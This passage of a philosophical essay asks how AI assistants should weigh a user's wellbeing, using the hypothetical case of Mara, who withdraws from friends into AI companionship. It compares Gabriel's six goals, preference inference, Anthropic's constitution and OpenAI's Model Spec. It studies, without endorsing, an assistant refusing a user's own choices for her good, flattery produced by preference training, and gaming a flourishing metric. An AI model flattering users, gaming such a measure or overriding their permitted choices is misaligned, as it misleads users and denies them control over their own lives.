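We could rescale the theories so that the difference between the best and worst options is always 1. The result would be 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. But this treats every decision as equally important on every theory. A theory on which Mara would gain a little pleasure would have the same influence, for a given credence, as a theory on which she would lose most of what makes her life good.

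Following only the most likely theory avoids comparing units across theories, but it can have perverse results. If the assistant gave hedonism a 40% probability and gave 30% to each of two theories on which the withdrawal is bad for her, it would follow hedonism even though it believed the withdrawal was probably bad for her.

It seems better to look first for an option acceptable on all the theories. Suppose Mara talked to the assistant four evenings a week and saw friends on the others, which gave her a pleasure of 24 and net desire fulfilment of 10, compared with 20 and 7 without the assistant. The full withdrawal would give her 26 and 12, so a hedonist and a summative desire theorist would prefer it, but both would still count the four-evening arrangement as an improvement on having no assistant. A list theorist could accept the arrangement because Mara keeps her friends. Such a compromise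 is not always available. For example, if half of Mara's savings would pay for no treatment at all, she cannot satisfy everyone by giving half.

### What this means for Mara

The mistaken move is the easiest of the three cases, because most of the theories agree that the post would leave Mara worse off, and her mistake is about facts. The assistant should warn her and suggest a trial stay. If she still wants the post, it should help her get it. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, suggests considering how severe and likely a harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects anyone else. The harm to Mara would build up over years and fall mainly on her, and she could resign and come home.

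With the knowing gift, the assistant has almost nothing to tell her. It could check that the hospital's account is genuine and that nobody is pressuring her, since either check might show that she was less informed or less free than she seemed. If neither finds a problem, a soft paternalist has no grounds for stopping her, and only a hard paternalist would want the assistant to refuse for her own good. Considering only her wellbeing also leaves out the stranger, who would lose the treatment if the assistant refused.

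The contented withdrawal is harder because Mara asks for company one evening at a time and never makes one large, risky request. Any one evening does her almost no harm, so an assistant that judged each request separately would never find enough reason to refuse, or perhaps even to mention her withdrawal. It would have to consider the evenings together, and do so while she still wants friends.

If the assistant warned her then, she could set her own limit, such as four evenings a week, and it would be following her instructions when it turned her away on a fifth. If she asked it to drop the limit several years later, it could remind her why she had set it, but under Mill's principle the decision would still be hers.

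## What AI developers and researchers propose

Mara's assistant will consider her evenings as a whole only if its developers have trained it to look at more than her latest request. Their choice of what it should look for implies some view of what is good for her, whether or not they state one. Her contented withdrawal is a hard test of these views because she gets more pleasure and more of what she wants but loses her friends.

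### Six goals for an assistant

Gabriel considers six things that an AI acting for one person could aim to do. In the contented withdrawal they lead to different behaviour:

| Goal | What the assistant does | In the contented withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What Mara tells it to do | Keeps her company |
| Intentions | What she means by her instructions | Keeps her company |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Keeps her company, and offers more of it as she chooses it more often |
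| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Depends on when she learns the facts |
| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Tries to protect her friendships and her learning |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or society defines it | Depends on whose values it follows |

Revealed preferences are close to the actual-desire theory, informed preferences to the informed-desire theory, and interests, as Gabriel describes them, to the objective-list theory. Much technical work tries to make AI systems do what people intend rather than what they literally ask for, which would have saved King Midas but would not help Mara.

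### Reading preferences from choices

Revealed preferences are attractive to engineers because behaviour is something a system can observe. The assistant watches what Mara does, works out what she is pursuing and helps her get it. To do this, it needs an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the most common one in AI research, called Boltzmann rationality:

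**probability of a choice ∝ exp(β × expected utility of that choice)**

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose Mara spends nine evenings in ten with the assistant and one with friends. The odds are 9 to 1, so β times the difference in utility is ln 9, or about 2.2. She therefore values an evening with the assistant 2.2 units more than one with friends if β is 1, and 4.4 units more if β is 0.5.

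If β is −1, Mara values an evening with her friends more by 2.2 units and keeps choosing the option she values less. This is implausible, but it fits her behaviour equally well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that even favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out such possibilities. The assistant therefore has to assume something about how rational Mara is before it can infer what she wants from her choices.

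Gabriel adds that people reveal preferences only about choices they actually face, so an assistant would learn little about what Mara would want in an emergency. But he also doubts that revealed preferences should have authority even if an assistant could read them correctly, for three reasons:

- People prefer things that harm them, because they don't know the consequences, are addicted, give the future too little weight or want to hurt themselves.
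- People have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious.
- People's preferences are often adaptive.

The first objection applies to Mara only if the withdrawal harms her, and the theories disagree about whether it does. The point about adaptation fits her better, but not exactly, because Sen's examples are people who got used to having too little, while Mara got used to company that was always available.

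Developers also use preferences to train language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developers train the assistant to write replies that this second model scores highly. Laukkonen and colleagues object that people may prefer flattery over truth, or quick answers over understanding.

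Suppose Mara tells a chatbot that she is skipping a friend's birthday. The chatbot could ask what she would like to talk about instead, or it could ask whether she is sure. If most of the people comparing these replies find the first more pleasant, training will make replies like it more common, even though nobody has judged how a thousand of them would affect her friendships.

### Interests as a limit

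Informed preferences would remove some of these errors. But a system has to correct what it observes to find a person's informed preferences, and Gabriel points out that it is then no longer simply learning from behaviour. He also cites David Hume's view that a person can be fully informed and choose the best means to her ends, whatever those ends are, which implies that she could still want to harm herself.

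Some philosophers reply that a rational person also has worthwhile aims, and would not spend her life counting blades of grass if doing so harmed her health and relationships. Gabriel thinks this view is too contested to guide AI, because even people who accept it disagree about which aims are worthwhile.

Gabriel is more sympathetic to interests. He mentions health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. An AI that served these interests would not help people harm themselves, and would be less likely to harm others. He therefore suggests, as a rough limit alongside safety, that AI should not act against people's interests.

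Gabriel argues that disagreement about wellbeing is fairly narrow because most people accept that it has certain core elements. This is convincing for food and shelter, but less so for a case like Mara's, in which someone has stopped wanting friends and is happier than before. A hedonist and an objective-list theorist can agree that friends are usually good for people and still disagree completely about her. Gabriel's limit would protect her friendships only if developers sided with the objective-list theorist.

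Taken strictly, the limit would also stop an assistant from helping with Mara's knowing gift if losing her savings is against her interests. Gabriel gives a reason not to take it so strictly. Interests alone don't determine how to weigh one person's claims against another's or whether future people and animals count, and an AI that considers only interests may overlook things such as the value of the natural environment. People also aren't entitled to everything that benefits them, so an assistant shouldn't help a thief steal even if stealing would benefit him.

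For these reasons Gabriel favors aligning AI with values. Moral principles can combine a person's instructions with limits on what the AI may do for her. One of his examples is Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. An assistant that followed this principle would probably treat Mara's withdrawal as her own affair, although her friends lose something too.

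### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop using preferences as the target. They think learning from rewards suits only narrow tasks, in which people are willing to measure everything they care about on one scale. They propose that a system with a narrow job should meet the standards of that job, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in those standards would negotiate them.

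People already judge many roles this way without a theory of wellbeing. A good tutor doesn't write a pupil's essay, even if the pupil begs. A good interpreter translates a foolish remark faithfully, even when the speaker would be better off if nobody understood it.

This approach has an advantage in the case of Mara's contented withdrawal, because a standard need not change when her preferences do. If a good assistant asks about her friends in the first year, it can still ask in the fifth, when she has lost interest in them.

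But a good assistant might not ask. A good butler would bring her what she wanted without comment, while a good friend would mention the birthday. People have had centuries to work out what a butler owes his employer, but they have only just begun to consider what an AI companion owes its user. Hedonists and list theorists will probably want different standards for AI companions, so the proposal moves their disagreement about wellbeing into the negotiation over those standards, where people can at least argue about it openly.

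In later work, Laukkonen and colleagues accept that the standards of a role may sometimes override a person's preferences. They also describe a proposal called full-stack alignment, whose supporters argue that developers cannot align a model separately from the organisations and institutions around it. This seems right about companions, because a company that earned money from every hour of conversation would have a reason to prefer the butler's standards to the friend's.

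### What Anthropic asks of its model

Two large developers have published documents describing how they want their assistants to behave. In its constitution of January 2026, Anthropic tells its model Claude to consider a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards for a reply, autonomy and wellbeing. Anthropic wants Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and to care about their wellbeing, "giving appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user", but "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

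Anthropic does not want Claude to encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". People who ask for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn to write it themselves. If people rely on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support.

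The reflection test resembles the ideal-advisor theory and has the same problem in Mara's case, because her answer depends on when she reflects. Anthropic doesn't specify when the person should reflect.

Anthropic gives clearer guidance in another passage. Claude can draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life, so that it doesn't impose its own idea of a good life. Anthropic lists flattery and fostering isolation among the things people see as corrosive, and honesty and encouraging genuine connection among those they see as real care. In practice this works like a short objective list. It counts against Mara's contented withdrawal, though someone could argue that an assistant that only accepts her invitations isn't fostering her isolation.

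Anthropic mostly relies on Claude's judgement here, because rules can fail in situations that nobody foresaw. Its example is a rule that Claude must always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions. Claude might follow the rule even when doing so didn't help the person, and learn from this to care more about protecting itself than about helping people. Judgement would let Claude treat Mara differently from a woman who has always thrived on solitude, provided it could tell them apart.

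### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI puts more emphasis on following instructions. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The models should follow a chain of command that gives priority to OpenAI's instructions, then to those of developers who build on the models, then to users'. If the models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people.

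One of its examples is a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business. By the same reasoning, one might expect the model to keep Mara company for as long as she liked.

But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out these rules, contains an exception that closely fits her case. Its section "Respect real-world ties" forbids any relationship with a user that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". OpenAI added this rule in October 2025 at the highest level of authority, so neither developers nor users can override it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a revision in August 2026 clarified how the assistant should relate to teenagers, but the notes mention no change to this rule for adults.

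The word "desire" is important because Mara may still be able to see her friends, but the evenings have removed her wish to. The rule forbids this even if she never complains. It doesn't apply to a contented recluse who never wanted company, because the assistant hasn't undermined anything. A list theorist could support the rule because friendship is good for people, and someone with a preference-affecting view could support it to protect the desires people already have.

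OpenAI stresses autonomy more than Anthropic does, yet it gives Mara less choice on this subject. Suppose the assistant told her at the start what the evenings would lead to, and she agreed to go on. Claude might be able to accept her decision, since Anthropic asks it to respect her right to run her own life. An OpenAI model could not, because users cannot waive a rule at this level.

The examples accompanying the rule are gentler than the word "forbid" suggests. When a user feels like cutting off all his friends, the recommended reply is to sympathise, warn him that he might feel even more alone in the long run, and ask whether he has told them how he feels. The warning gives him a hedonist's reason to keep his friends. It is a good reason for most people, but the warning would be false for Mara, who never becomes lonely. An honest assistant would need to give her a different reason, such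 as that friendship is worth having in itself. OpenAI generally advises models to present different perspectives on moral questions without taking a side, so it is unclear how strongly a model could argue this.

OpenAI also commits to optimising its models' replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is sensible, but it requires a judgement about which time is beneficial. A hedonist would count Mara's evenings as beneficial, but a list theorist probably would not.

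### Aiming at flourishing

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, think alignment research has focused too much on preventing harm. They compare it with twentieth-century psychology, in which researchers learned a great deal about mental illness before they looked closely at what makes a life go well. An assistant could obey every safety rule and still do people little good. They propose "positive alignment", in which developers would keep the safety rules but also train AI to support human flourishing.

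Some researchers suggest that training an AI assistant to aim at a person's good might also prevent some harms. Developers now tend to correct faults such as flattery one at a time, often after the damage has occurred, whereas such an assistant might not flatter people in the first place. The researchers cite evidence that positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms. This makes the idea worth testing, but people's recovery from depression is weak evidence of how a language model will respond to training.

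Laukkonen and colleagues divide theories of wellbeing into hedonic, desire, objective-list and perfectionist theories, and decline to choose one. They think the elements of wellbeing support each other, because developing virtues helps a person achieve worthwhile goals, and achieving those goals brings her satisfaction and happiness.

This is often true, and when it is, an assistant doesn't need to know which theory is correct. But in the contented withdrawal, the elements of wellbeing conflict, and an assistant that tried to balance them would still have to weigh Mara's pleasure against her friendships.

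They answer the charge of paternalism with consented guidance, in which people choose the goals themselves. One person might want an assistant that only follows instructions, while another might want one that supports her long-term development and holds her to her own aims.

This works well for Mara at first. If she chose an assistant that supported her development, it could encourage her to keep her Thursdays free for friends, and she could hardly call that an imposition. But after a year she might switch to one that only follows instructions. Laukkonen and colleagues would presumably let her, since they want people to keep control of the goals. Their proposal would then protect her only as long as she wanted it to, much like the limit of four evenings a week she might set for herself.

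They also compare the assistant to a doctor or a lawyer. A client hires a lawyer for knowledge and judgement as well as to carry out instructions, but the client makes the final choice. The law generally requires lawyers to put their clients' interests before their own, and one could hold assistants to a similar duty of loyalty. This would be valuable protection against a company that wanted to keep Mara talking because it made money from her, but it would not settle what her interests are. A lawyer and her client usually agree that winning the case would be good for the client, whereas Mara's assistant could be entirely loyal and still not know whether to mention her friends.

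### Who decides what flourishing is?

Each of these proposals lets somebody decide what is good for people. In Gabriel's interest-based approach, whoever writes the list of interests decides. Anthropic and OpenAI write their own documents, though both take outside advice. OpenAI argues that explicit rules are better here than a general instruction to be helpful and safe, because people can read and dispute a rule. With only a general instruction, the model would make these decisions itself. Mara's friends could at least point to the rule on real-world ties and complain that the assistant had broken it.

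Gabriel thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing principles, because people who reasonably disagree about morality still have to live with the same technology. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly want the people affected to agree on standards. Laukkonen and colleagues prefer many centres of authority, so that communities can adapt assistants to their own values. They also mention an existing method in which members of the public deliberate about the principles a model should follow.

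A fair procedure can make it legitimate for an assistant to behave in a certain way, but it can't show that the behaviour is good for a particular person. If 70% of the public voted for assistants that encourage friendship, a company would have a good reason to build them, but the vote wouldn't affect how well off Mara is without friends.

Letting each user choose avoids a vote but doesn't remove the company's influence, because someone has to set the default, and that person decides for every user who never changes it. If the default assistant just follows instructions, Mara may begin her evenings without knowing that another kind of assistant exists.

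### How would anyone know it had worked?

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. OpenAI has published a set of tests to measure how closely its models do, using a small number of examples to cover as many of its rules as possible. Such tests can show whether a model gives a suitable reply to a user thinking of dropping her friends. But the rule on real-world ties is about a relationship, and Mara's assistant could give a suitable reply every night for three years while her desire for human company faded. Only a study that followed users over a similar period could detect this.

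Anthropic wants people to "leave their interactions with Claude feeling better off". If it measured success by asking people whether they felt better off, Mara would say yes every evening. This measure would miss other things Anthropic values, such as genuine connection and personal growth.

Laukkonen and colleagues cite research on broader measures of flourishing, which cover health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. But combining these into a single score would require weighting them, and the theories disagree about the weights. Laukkonen and colleagues also acknowledge that tests for positive outcomes are only beginning to appear.

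Training an assistant to raise such a score would also be risky. Gabriel warns that even a nearly correct measure can lead to disastrous results when a system pursues it hard enough. If the measure counted social engagements, the assistant could fill Mara's calendar with people she hardly knew. If it tracked how well others understood her, the assistant could raise the score by becoming one of those who understood her. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt almost as well understood by an agreeable AI as by the people in their lives.

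The standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose would be easier to check, because they concern what the assistant does. Researchers could check whether it noticed that Mara was turning down invitations, told her so while she still cared, and respected her answer. People often judge doctors this way, and don't blame a doctor who gave the right treatment to a patient who didn't recover. But patients also want to know whether the treatment works. An assistant could meet every standard of conduct with a million users and leave most of them with fewer friends, and someone would have to decide whether that was a failure.
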